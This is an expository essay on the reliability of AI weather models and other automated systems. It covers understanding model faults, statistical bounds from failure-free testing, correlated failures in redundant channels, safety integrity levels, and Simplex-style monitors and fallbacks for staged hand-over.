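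In their 1983 report for the European Commission, *Mismatch between Machine Representations and Human Concepts*, Danny Kopec and Donald Michie warned that a machine may represent a problem in terms that match no human concept, so that the people responsible for it can't follow or check what it does. They wanted designers to build systems whose reasoning stays within the limits of human memory and calculation.

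Whether Sullivan's position or theirs fits better depends on how much time is available. A weather service can spend months gathering evidence about a link. A reactor operator with two minutes to respond can't, so the operator must either be able to follow the machine's reasoning or have some other protection from its mistakes.

In *The Hidden Costs of Automated Thinking* (2019), Jonathan Zittrain says people take on "intellectual debt" when they use an answer that works without knowing why. The debt can be worth taking on, as when doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone could explain how it relieved pain. Zittrain worries more that these debts combine when systems interact. The false rain is a small example, because a change to one program produced a fault in another that depended on it. ECMWF could trace the fault partly because it ran both programs. If one company had supplied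 the starting data and another the network, each might have had good reason to blame the other.

People may also fail to notice what they don't understand. In *Artificial Intelligence and Illusions of Understanding in Scientific Research*, Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett (2024) warn that scientists who rely on AI may think they understand a subject more deeply than they do. They may also study only the questions their tools can handle while believing they have covered the whole field. Messeri and Crockett base this argument on research on human reasoning and don't measure how often the illusions occur in laboratories or forecast offices. Still, a simple precaution is to ask staff to explain a forecast before they see anyone else's explanation.

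### Opaque parts of physics-based models

A fair comparison between AI weather models and the older method should recognise that people didn't completely understand the older method either. The equations of motion are well understood, but clouds and thunderstorms are often smaller than the gaps between a global model's grid points, so developers represent their effects with simplified formulas called parametrisations. Some of the numbers in those formulas have no precise measured value, and developers adjust them until the results look right. Cycle 49r1 introduced a scheme that randomly varies uncertain numbers like these across the ensemble.

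After a physics-based weather model has been adjusted for years, one of its errors can offset another, so a more realistic formula can make the forecast worse. Understanding the equations also doesn't guarantee that known faults can be fixed. *Assessing the physical realism of AI-based weather forecasts* (Karmouche, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI model AIFS predicts temperature better than physics-based models during long spells of winter high pressure, when physics-based forecasts have long had systematic errors.

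Useful predictions have also often come before theory. Vafa and colleagues give the example of animal breeders, who noticed patterns in the traits of offspring long before Gregor Mendel's theory of inheritance. People would have missed many benefits if they had waited for an explanation before using a good prediction. A weather service shouldn't reject a better hurricane forecast just because nobody can fully explain it.

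These examples don't show that an explanation will come without further work, though. Newton could work from Kepler's laws, which are short and simple, but a network's weights are much harder to build an explanation from.

### Physical structure inside AI weather models

Researchers can test whether a network has learned cause and effect by giving it situations whose outcome is known from theory. Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam (2024) did this with Pangu-Weather in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep Learning Weather Prediction Model*. They started from long-term average conditions, which are much smoother than any real day's weather, and added disturbances.

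A steady source of heat in the tropics produced the pattern of winds and waves that theory predicts. A disturbance in the jet stream over the North Pacific grew into a realistic storm with fronts. After a change to the pressure pattern but not the winds, the two came into balance within about six hours. A small area of low pressure over the subtropical Atlantic became a hurricane if it was deep enough, but not when the air had no moisture.

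The hurricane result is a correct answer to a "what if" question far from anything in the training data, and a network that only looked up similar past days would be unlikely to produce it. Pangu-Weather failed a different test, which Tobias Selz and George Craig (2023) describe in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* They gave it starting states that differed by tiny amounts. Theory and physics-based models indicate that such differences grow very quickly at first in the real atmosphere, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast, but in Pangu-Weather they did not grow quickly at first. A scientist who used it to study how far ahead weather is predictable in principle would have wrongly concluded that there is no limit.

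It makes sense to judge how far to trust these models separately for each type of "what if" question, because good answers about moisture and hurricanes don't show that the models will give good answers about tiny errors or wet soil.

Other researchers look inside the network by calculating how much a chosen output would change if each input changed slightly. Perkan (2025) describes the resulting saliency maps as a way to diagnose errors. For a spot of false rain, such a map could in principle show that the network relied on the soil underneath, but a person would still have to judge whether relying on it makes sense. Higgs (2026) notes that specialists in data assimilation already use closely related calculations, so part of the old expertise transfers to the new models.

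Moldovan and colleagues managed to explain one common fault with simple arithmetic. AI weather models tend to predict too much drizzle, and an earlier AIFS even produced negative rainfall. Training with squared error pushes a prediction p towards the true value y with a strength of 2(p − y), where a negative result means "raise the prediction". Two quite different mistakes can therefore get the same correction:

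| Situation | Prediction | Truth | 2(p − y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry place, impossible negative rain | −0.2 mm | 0 mm | −0.4 |
| Light rain, underestimated | 0.25 mm | 0.45 mm | −0.4 |

The training program kept raising predictions for dry places, and many ended up slightly above zero, as drizzle. In the newer AIFS, the last layer changes negative numbers to zero before the program calculates the error, so training no longer pushes predictions for dry places upwards. In one five-day forecast, about 30% of the map had no rain with this layer, compared with 10% without it. When the team retrained the same network without the layer, it lost most of the improvement in rainfall scores. This test makes the explanation much stronger than one that was only plausible after the fact.

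Moldovan and colleagues then looked at the negative numbers that the last layer hides. These were strongly negative over deserts such as the Sahara and nearer zero close to rain. Where AIFS predicted moderate rain, the strongest link was with rising air, as a meteorologist would expect. They see this as evidence that the network represents dryness in a physically meaningful way, but the results support a more modest claim, because the correlations with moisture were about 0.3, which explains only about 9% of the variation, and came from a single forecast.

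Karmouche and colleagues found that AIFS captured the tracks and large-scale fronts of two Atlantic storms well but blurred their sharpest features and underestimated the strongest winds. The balance between wind and pressure in its forecasts also differed systematically from that in physics-based models.

### The older understanding still in use

Moldovan and colleagues note that most AI weather models still rely on physics-based ones, because they use ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analyses for training and live forecasts. Where nobody measured the wind, these models learn from values that physical equations helped to calculate. The success of AIFS is therefore weak evidence that forecasting can do without physics.

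Networks can inherit errors from such data, as Perkan points out, and some would be hard to detect. In ECMWF's tests from February 2025, convection (rising columns of warm air, as in thunderstorms) produced 47% of the world's rain in AIFS and 56% in the IFS, although total rainfall was similar. ECMWF says the true figure is hard to establish. An ordinary rain gauge records how much rain falls but not what kind of cloud it fell from.

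A network can also benefit from training data that aren't fully consistent. The near-surface temperatures used to train AIFS draw on thermometer readings that ERA5 didn't use to simulate the air above, so they sometimes don't fit the simulation. According to ECMWF, AIFS's near-surface temperatures are often much more accurate than the IFS's in those situations.

This dependence may shrink if ECMWF's work on forecasting directly from observations succeeds. According to Pinnington, the experimental system doesn't need a detailed physical model of how each instrument works. *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025) still uses established data assimilation methods to study one such system, including one that estimates how much each observation affects the forecast's error.

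For now, ECMWF is still investing in physics. Roberts and colleagues describe a new IFS version that will underpin ERA6, the successor to ERA5. If a centre like ECMWF closed its physics-based model to save money but could get starting data elsewhere, its AI forecasts would not get worse the next day. But it would gradually lose its source of new training data and the staff most able to notice that soil moisture had changed. A smaller service that already takes its data from ECMWF would lose less, because it has less of that knowledge to begin with.

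### A checklist for recording what a hand-over would cost

An organisation should fill this in before the hand-over, while the people who know the old method are still doing the work. "Nobody" is an acceptable answer, as long as the organisation records it.

1. For each of the four uses of understanding, give a recent example from the old method and name the person who supplied it. Say who or what will do the job afterwards.
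2. List the people who are owed an explanation, such as the public or a regulator, and check whether the machine's outputs are enough to build one.
3. List every input, who maintains it and whom they must tell before changing it. Include the version of any program that produces the data.
4. Write down which outputs would be physically impossible or very suspicious, such as heavy rain from a clear sky, and who or what will look for them.
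5. List the conditions in which the machine should fail or might fail. Mark each one as a test result, a physical argument or a guess.
6. Collect the "what if" questions that the organisation has had to answer in recent years. Try the machine on those with known answers, and keep another tool for the types that it gets wrong.
7. Record what the machine still takes from the old method, including training data, starting data and a fallback. Estimate the yearly cost of keeping each one, with enough staff to stay in practice.
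8. Rehearse a diagnosis. Alter one input without telling the team which, and time how long they take to find it. ECMWF built AIFS itself, and its corrected version still arrived more than five months after the first one went into operation.
9. Name the unexplained results that the organisation has decided to accept, with a date for looking at each of them again.

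## How much testing would show that a machine is reliable enough

If nobody can tell from a machine's design when it will fail, the case for trusting it depends mostly on its test record. Even a perfect record supports a weaker claim about reliability than people tend to expect.

### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a machine has the same unknown probability p of failing each time it is needed, whatever happened the other times. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean trials, a tester can ask how large p could be before such a run would be surprising, where "surprising" usually means a chance of 5% or less:

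(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The result, 3/n, is the 95% upper bound on the failure probability. With only a few trials, the exact bound, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is better. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives it for small medical trials in which no patient suffers the harm in question.

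If a test of length n produces no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence and 4.6/n at 99%. One failure raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n, so the test must be more than 50% longer to establish the same bound.

Three cases show how much the answer depends on the task.

A reactor shutdown system might need a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 10,000. Showing this takes about 30,000 demands without a failure. A test rig that simulates one demand a minute could run them in three weeks, but it would take 30,000 years to observe that many real emergencies at a plant that has one a year.

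A system that must work continuously might be allowed one failure per billion hours, a figure that comes from civil aviation. Showing this takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need 340 years. The requirement is not unreasonable, since even at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*).

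A planetary landing system gets only a handful of attempts. Five successes in five attempts give a 95% upper confidence bound of 45% on the probability of failure, and ten in ten give a bound of 26%.

### Why a weather model's millions of checks count for less

It seems far easier to show that a global weather model is reliable. A service that compares two AIFS forecasts a day with the weather at more than 500,000 grid points makes about 365 million comparisons a year. With that number as n, the 3/n rule would suggest a failure probability below one in 100 million.

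Errors at neighbouring points and successive times tend to occur together, so the comparisons aren't independent and the rule doesn't apply. A fault can also stay in one place, as the false rain in AIFS did, so a year of checks at that point would find the same fault hundreds of times.

A standard formula gives a sense of the loss. If m errors have an average correlation of r with each other, they contain about as much information about the average error as this many independent ones:

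m / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

If 500,000 grid points had a correlation of only 0.01 with one another (an invented figure), they would provide about as much information as 100 independent points. Adding more grid points would hardly change that number, because it can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation.

Weather models are much easier to test than protection systems. Comparing a forecast with the observed weather shows the size of the error, so a tester learns something from every forecast, whereas a shutdown system gives the same result every time until it fails. A weather service can also tolerate an occasional poor forecast. Testing is harder for events that occur once in decades, because the service has few independent cases of them.

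### What a clean trial has to be like

The arithmetic assumes that the trials resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability is specific to the environment it runs in, and they knew of no way to convert a result from one environment to another. ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international report that India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), applies the same condition to AI. A statistical bound on a network's error rate holds only if the test data are similar enough to the data the network will receive in use.

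That report also suggests including rare but harmful events in the data more often than they occur, in proportion to their risk. This makes sense for finding faults, but the tester must then adjust for the extra events before giving a failure probability for ordinary use.

The machine also has to stay the same throughout the test. If a team repairs a fault and keeps counting, it is adding up trials of two different machines. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad repair could make a program worse by any amount, so confidence in the repair has to come from another long run without failures. Retraining alters a whole neural network, so a strict tester would restart the count from zero afterward.

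Engineers can use reliability growth models to extrapolate from the faults they have already removed, but this approach runs into diminishing returns because frequent faults show up first. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, nearly 12 times as much testing raised the average time between failures less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

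### Two papers on the limits of testing

In 1993, two pairs of researchers concluded that testing could not establish the reliability that designers were claiming for critical software. One pair, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, considered a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*). Waiting for its first failure would take over a million years on average, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

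They also tried a growth model on six experimental programs. In one, removing six faults cut the chance of failure per input from 98% to less than 0.1%. If that trend continued, the team would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the last of them would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that make decisions rarely and that testers can run quickly. If a system takes one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing drop to 1.3 years. The tester also needs a quick way to check each answer. A rover's route planner makes few decisions, but simulating a whole drive probably takes much longer than a tenth of a second.

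Neither paper offers a full replacement for testing, though between them they discuss most of the candidates.

*Simulation* supplies trials cheaply, but they are trials in the simulator's world. Littlewood and Strigini describe a cautious way to handle any assumption like this one, which is to count the system as failing whenever the assumption is false:

P(failure) ≤ P(failure if the assumption holds) + P(the assumption is false)

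A million simulated landings without a failure would make the first term about 3 in a million. But if there is a 1% chance that the simulator leaves out something that would crash the lander, the total is still about 1%. Another million runs won't reduce it, though comparing the simulator with physical tests might.

*Formal proof* shows mathematically that a design has some property, such as never sending two contradictory commands. It covers every input, which no test can do. But proofs can contain mistakes, and they rely on a description of the machine and its surroundings that may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini thought proof might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, though in 1993 they believed no such problems yet existed.

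A simple design makes the other methods easier to use. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal proof is practical only if engineers design the system for it, and that calculating reliability requires a system with few interacting parts. A large neural network is close to the opposite of what they recommend.

*Prior experience* is the most familiar argument for reliability, but it is weak when it rests on only a few earlier products. If a development method has succeeded s times out of s, and there was no earlier reason to expect success or failure, the chance that it succeeds next time is (s + 1)/(s + 2). Eight successes out of eight give a 90% chance, and a 99% chance requires 98 out of 98. All the earlier products must also be similar to the new one in ways that nobody knows how to measure.

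Butler and Finelli see a choice between accepting lower reliability targets and giving up on measuring reliability by experiment, and find neither appealing. Littlewood and Strigini instead suggest designing the surroundings so that no single piece of software needs extreme reliability. They cite a British nuclear guideline under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed greater reliability had to get it from separate safeguards. This advice is more useful to someone deciding whether to hand a task to a machine, because testing on 30,000 realistic demands is often feasible, while testing for 3 billion hours never is.

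### Putting a number on prior evidence

Bayesian statistics starts with a probability based on earlier evidence and updates it with test results. Littlewood and Strigini show that, with no earlier evidence, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has only a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without one. In an example with a target of a million hours and a test of 1,000, the reviewer essentially had to believe the system would meet the target before the test began.

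Good prior evidence can help a lot with more modest targets. Suppose a reviewer thinks a simple shutdown program is probably free of faults, with a doubt d that it isn't. If there is a fault, it causes a failure with probability p on each demand. After n clean demands,

chance of failure next time = d × p × (1 − p)ⁿ / [1 − d + d × (1 − p)ⁿ]

The reviewer doesn't know p but can assume the worst value, which is close to 1/n. A fault that caused failures much more often than that would probably have shown up in the test, and one that caused them much less often would matter less. The table gives the number of demands without a failure needed to bring the chance of failure on the next demand down to 1 in 100,000.

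| Belief before the test | Clean demands needed |
|---|---|
| 99% sure there is no fault | About 370 |
| 90% sure | About 3,900 |
| 50% sure | About 28,000 |
| No view about the failure rate | About 100,000 |

So strong prior evidence can replace more than 99% of the testing. But if the 99% prior confidence was too high and 50% would have been fair, 370 demands without a failure support a claim of only about one failure in 1,300 demands, which is 75 times worse than the target. The test results would not reveal the mistake, because they would be the same in both cases.

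A reviewer should therefore ask where the prior came from before asking about the test. A prior of 99% might be defensible for a short program with a checked proof, but it would be very hard to defend for a large neural network, because training reduces errors without ruling any out.

### Two channels that fail together

Redundancy could get around these limits if the redundant channels failed independently. A team could then test each of two channels a few thousand times, show that each fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and multiply the two rates to show that both fail together at most once in a million.

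Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures come from a cause that affects both. Then

P(both fail) = 0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001

That is one in 10,000, about 100 times worse. Nearly all of the risk comes from the shared failures, so adding a third channel exposed to the same cause would barely reduce it.

Channels can fail together even without an obvious shared part. Suppose 1% of situations are difficult, and each channel fails in 10% of those and never in the rest. Each channel still fails once in 1,000 situations overall, but both fail together in 1% × 10% × 10% of situations, which is again one in 10,000. The two failures are independent within any one situation, but they are correlated overall because both channels fail only in difficult situations.

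Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program, written by separate teams, on a million inputs. Versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Diversity still helps, though much less than multiplying the versions' failure probabilities would suggest. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, find clear evidence of some gain over a single version.

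Testing can't easily show that two channels are independent enough, either. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so independent versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, joint failures are about a thousand times more frequent than calculated, yet a test lasting 100 years would most likely contain none.

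Multiplying failure probabilities is hard to justify for two neural networks trained on the same data. Different random starting weights may give them different everyday errors, but both are affected by any gap in the data. The FourCastNet version trained without strong cyclones failed to predict the most intense ones, and a second network trained on the same reduced data would very probably have failed on the same storms. Two networks can also share live inputs. If both had learned AIFS's mistaken link between soil moisture and rain, the changed soil data would have caused errors in both at once.

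Agreement between such networks is therefore weak evidence that they are right, though disagreement is a useful warning. The Bureau of Indian Standards text lists ways to make networks more diverse, including different training data, sensors, teams and kinds of AI. It also calls for anyone who relies on redundancy to show by simulation that common-cause failures are absent. That may work for a modest reliability target. But for a failure rate of one in a million, the 3/n rule requires 3 million failure-free trials of the pair, so redundancy doesn't shorten the test if nobody can prove that the networks fail independently.

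### Safety integrity levels and learned components

IEC 61508, an International Electrotechnical Commission standard for electronic safety systems, gives industry a common scale for these targets. Its four safety integrity levels (SILs) specify how reliable a safety function must be. If a dangerous condition arises once in 10 years and the owner will accept one accident in 20,000 years, the safety function may fail at most once in 2,000 demands, which falls in SIL 3.

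The standard has separate limits for functions needed occasionally and functions that run constantly. The last two columns apply the 3/n rule to the least demanding end of each level.

| Level | Failure probability per demand | Failures per hour, continuous use | Clean demands needed | Clean running time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 30 | 34 years |
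| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 300 | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,000 | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 30,000 | 34,000 years |

The British nuclear guideline in effect ruled out SIL 4 claims for software.

A SIL describes a whole safety function, including its sensors and the equipment that carries out the action, so a supplier who offers a "SIL 3 neural network" is misusing the term. For software, the standard relies heavily on how carefully people specify, write and check it. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the standard highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, although another part of the standard states that such testing can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability.

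The edition in force dates from 2010 and wasn't written for learned components. TR 5469 sorts AI into three classes. Existing safety standards can cover Class I, which includes models whose workings engineers can analyse and verify. They cover Class II only partly, so developers need extra methods. For Class III, the report identified no adequate set of methods. It also separates uses by how much they affect safety, and allows a component to keep learning in service only at the lowest level, where the existing standards apply whatever the class.

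The third edition of IEC 61508 will adopt these classes. BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the British standards body's page for the draft, puts Class I software within the draft's scope, and Class II only in combination with a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. A SIL can apply to the hardware running any of the three classes. A supplier could therefore truthfully quote a SIL for the processor that runs a Class III network, and a buyer might easily mistake it for a claim about the network.

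These documents are unfinished. Voting on the new edition closes on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's 2026 entry, and publication is expected in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes the first part of TS 22440 as requirements for using AI inside safety functions and for using conventional safety functions to protect against AI. The part with worked examples was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*.

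For now, an organisation that puts a neural network inside a safety function must itself develop much of the argument that the network is reliable enough. This is easier if the network stays outside the safety function and a simpler system limits what the network can do.

### What testing alone can support

The figures below are 95% upper bounds that assume every trial succeeds and resembles real use. The test lengths for the reactor and landing rows are illustrative.

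| Task | Trials | Failure rate that testing supports | What other evidence must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature forecast for one town | Daily for a year | A gross error on fewer than 1 day in 120, or a weaker claim if errors come in spells | Record heat and cold |
| Hurricane forecast | The 13 Atlantic storms in the 2025 comparison | Badly wrong for fewer than 21% of storms | Rare kinds of storm |
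| Reactor shutdown software | 30,000 simulated demands | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands | Realism of the tests and causes shared with other channels |
| Reactor power controller | Ten years of continuous running | Fewer than one failure every 3.3 years | Conditions that never arose |
| AI route planning for a rover | The two drives of December 2025 | Fewer than 78% of drives | Nearly everything, through simulation and engineers' checks |
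| Planetary landing | Five landings of one design | Fewer than 45% of landings | Nearly everything, mostly through simulation and component tests |
| Nuclear launch decision | None | No figure | Everything |

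## Setting limits, independent checks and a fallback

If testing can't show that a large neural network is reliable enough, an organisation may still use it by making its failures survivable. Engineers usually do this by pairing the network with a simpler system that they can check thoroughly, and switching to the simpler system before harm becomes unavoidable. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described this design, the Simplex architecture, in the 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity".

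### The Simplex architecture

The design has three parts:

- a complex controller, which performs well but which nobody has verified;
- a simple controller, which performs less well but which engineers have verified;
- a run-time monitor, also verified, which lets the complex controller act only while the simple one could still recover.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with the task of sorting a list. Suppose a fast sorting program is too complicated to verify, but engineers have proved that a slow one is correct. The fast program runs first. A small verified program lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, then checks that the result is in order, which takes a single pass through the list. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program sorts the list, so the final list is correct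 whatever the fast program does.

A control command is harder to check because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one. Sha's solution checks only whether the system would still be recoverable after the command, so it allows poor but harmless commands.

Sha's main real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal controller is sophisticated software that Boeing wrote for the 777, and its secondary controller uses the control laws of the older 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of flight conditions in which the secondary controller can stabilise it.

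The unverified controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student F-16 pilot who passed out in a tight turn over Arizona in May 2016. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while an instructor in another aircraft radioed the student three times to recover. At about the third call, an automatic system levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

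The monitor's job gets no harder as the controller it checks becomes more complex, and engineers don't have to verify the monitor again when that controller changes. This is a big advantage with neural networks, because retraining one would otherwise mean restarting the reliability test.

Hobbs and colleagues warn that designers still need some confidence in the main controller even when a monitor checks it. Suppose the monitor and fallback together fail once in 10,000 handovers. There would be an accident about once in 10,000 years if the main controller had to hand over once a year, but about once every 27 years if it had to hand over every day.

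The design also doesn't work for some tasks. In *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, a dissertation that Sha supervised, Crenshaw (2008) points out that it only works if engineers can separate a minimum set of functions from the merely desirable ones. For a vehicle, the minimum might be to stop without hitting anything.

### One switching decision

A car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer avoid a crash. Hobbs and colleagues use this example to distinguish states that break no rule from the smaller set of states that are safe. The monitor has to use the smaller set, so its limit depends on what the fallback can do.

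Take a driverless test car with a top speed of 10 m/s. The fallback is to brake, which slows the car by 5 m/s every second. From top speed, the car needs this distance to stop:

stopping distance = speed² / (2 × braking) = 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 m

The danger limit is therefore 10 m from the wall, because braking any later would be too late. But the monitor takes a reading only every 0.1 seconds, and the brakes take another 0.4 seconds to work. In that half-second, the car can travel another 5 m:

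switching distance = danger limit + reaction time × fastest rate of change = 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 15 m

If the distance sensor can be wrong by half a metre, the engineers should add that half metre too. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) describes the same rule in general form, which is to shrink the recoverable region by the most the system could change in one time step.

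A fixed limit of 15 m is easy to verify but overcautious when the car is moving slowly. At 5 m/s, even if the complex controller accelerated by 2 m/s² during the half-second delay, the car would need only about 6.4 m to stop. A monitor that accounted for speed could leave the complex controller in charge for longer, but engineers would have more to verify, which can erode the simplicity that *Using simplicity to control complexity* relies on. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies the estimate of the fallback's recoverable region as the constraint on a safe switching rule.

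Engineers can calculate that region in advance or have the monitor simulate the fallback's manoeuvre from the present state. Simulation works better for complicated machines and changing surroundings, but errors affect its predictions more the further ahead it runs. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove that such run-time checks can also replace verifying the fallback in advance. In one of their case studies, the design prevented collisions among F-16s controlled by neural networks, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

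The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the complex controller. If it did so as soon as the car was 15.1 m from the wall, control could switch back and forth many times a minute. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues use a margin for returning control that is several times the margin for switching away. With a margin three times as wide, the complex controller would regain control only when the car was more than 25 m from the wall. Alternatively, the fallback can stay in control until a person releases it.

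In weather forecasting, the limit for switching to a fallback is a time rather than a distance. If a county needs a forecast by noon to decide whether to evacuate, and the fallback model takes several hours to run, finding a fault at 11 a.m. helps only if the fallback is already running.

### Limits outside a model and limits built into it

The monitor in a Simplex design sits outside the complex controller. Developers can also build limits into a neural network, as ECMWF did with AIFS.

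The earlier AIFS that sometimes predicted negative rain also predicted convective rain, the part that comes from rising warm air, separately from total rain, and the part often came out larger than the total. ECMWF dealt with the negative values by changing them to zero after the network had finished. Moldovan and colleagues instead put the limits in the network's last layer, which they call a bounding layer, so that the limits apply during training too. The limit on total rain is the change from negative numbers to zero that reduced the false drizzle. For convective rain, the layer takes another raw number from the network, c, forces it into the range from 0 to 1 and treats it as a share:

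convective rain = (c, limited to 0–1) × total rain

If total rain is 8 mm and c is 0.4, convective rain is 3.2 mm. If c is 1.3, the layer reduces it to 1 and all 8 mm is convective. Convective rain can't exceed total rain whatever weights the network has learned, so an engineer can be sure of this limit without understanding the rest of the network.

Rainfall scores improved by up to 12% over the previous version at short lead times, mainly because of the limit on total rain. Clipping the output afterwards can't have this effect, because it doesn't change what the network learns.

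The bounding layers do not enforce conservation of mass or energy. For example, the water that falls as rain need not match the water that leaves the air. Moldovan and colleagues expect the resulting errors to be small compared with other forecast errors over ten days, but they haven't measured how the errors build up in longer runs, so anyone who wanted to run AIFS for months would need to check that first.

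Built-in limits also can't catch an answer that is possible but wrong. The false rain of 2025 was a positive amount, so it would have passed both rules. An external check that compared rain with cloud and air pressure could have flagged it and directed users to the physics-based forecast at those points.

An external check also stays the same when developers retrain the network, and a different team can be responsible for it. But it can only reject or replace a bad answer, while a built-in limit can help the network produce a better one. It makes sense to use built-in limits to improve the network's answers and external checks to protect people when those answers are still bad. Developers should also record the network's raw output before any limit applies, because a network that repeatedly exceeds its limits may have a fault that the corrected output hides.

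### From advice to action

With a monitor and a fallback, people can hand over a task in stages. The table gives a procedure that an organisation could adapt.

| Stage | What the machine does | Move on when | Step back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Gives its output to people, who decide as before | It has passed tests on past cases, and staff know its usual errors | It gives impossible answers that nobody can explain |
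| Parallel running | Makes every decision live, but only the old method's decisions take effect | It has enough live cases to support the claimed failure rate, and the fallback has taken over successfully in drills | Its inputs change, or developers retrain it |
| Action within a narrow envelope | Acts where errors are reversible and the evidence is strongest | The monitor has stepped in no more often than expected, and staff can explain each case | The monitor steps in too often, or the fallback is out of service |
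| Wider envelope | Acts in one new set of conditions at a time | It has repeated the parallel run in those conditions | Any earlier trigger occurs; return to the last envelope that worked |

Weather services are at different stages of adopting AI models. The Met Office is assessing Google's WeatherNext 3 in experimental "sandboxes", separate from its operational forecasts. Spain's weather agency still finds its AI results worse than those of traditional models, mainly because the AI results smooth out extremes, according to Xataka's *La IA ya está cambiando la predicción del tiempo*. In the United States, the National Hurricane Center began using AI models in operations in late June 2025 and later added DeepMind's to its consensus aids. Averaging models limits the influence of any one of them. In a simple average of five, a 500 km error in one moves the result by only 100 km. This helps because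 individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next, as the center's Dan Brown told AFP in a report that The Straits Times published.

Advice can turn into delegation without anyone deciding that it should. Xataka reports that during Hurricane Isaias, US forecasters adjusted their official forecasts to resemble DeepMind's. They may well have been right, but the official forecast is then a poor test of the model because the two are no longer independent. A service that wants to compare them fairly should have some forecasters record their forecasts before they see the model's.

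Parallel running is also less informative for controllers than for forecasts. A forecast doesn't change the weather, so a model gets the same test whether or not anyone follows it. A controller's commands change what happens next, so while the old controller is still driving the car, nobody can find out whether the new one would correct its own mistakes or make them worse. The first real test comes when the new controller starts to act, which is the main reason to begin with a narrow envelope.

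Before the machine starts work, the organisation should write down the conditions for stepping back, with numbers where possible. Suppose engineers expect the monitor to intervene once per 1,000 hours. If interventions happen at random at that rate, there is an 8% chance of three or more in 1,000 hours and a 2% chance of four or more. Four would be a reasonable trigger, because it would rarely happen by chance. Any operator on duty should be able to order a step back, but a step forward should need approval from a named person who has seen the evidence.

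### Keeping a physics-based forecast that scores lower

The fallback for an AI weather model is usually a physics-based one, which takes far more computing power to run and now often scores worse. Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, report that ECMWF's AI forecasts beat its physics-based ones for most variables, with errors typically 5–15% smaller for forecasts several days ahead. The main exception they give is tropical cyclone strength.

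The argument for closing the physics-based model is that its budget could pay for, say, more observations or better warnings. AI forecasts need much less computing power. *Forecast-in-a-Box* (Remete, 2026) describes a package ECMWF is piloting that lets public institutions run them on desktop-like machines.

But a fallback doesn't need the better average score. It needs to be right on days when the main forecast is wrong, and people need to notice in time. A rough estimate of its yearly value is

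bad AI forecasts per year × share of those that the fallback gets right × share that forecasters notice in time × loss avoided each time

With invented numbers, the fallback is worth €20 million a year, which is 5 bad forecasts a year multiplied by a half, two-fifths and €20 million. The service should subtract from this the cost of the days when forecasters switch to the fallback but the AI model was right. If forecasters cannot tell which model is right, the fallback is worth very little, however independent it is.

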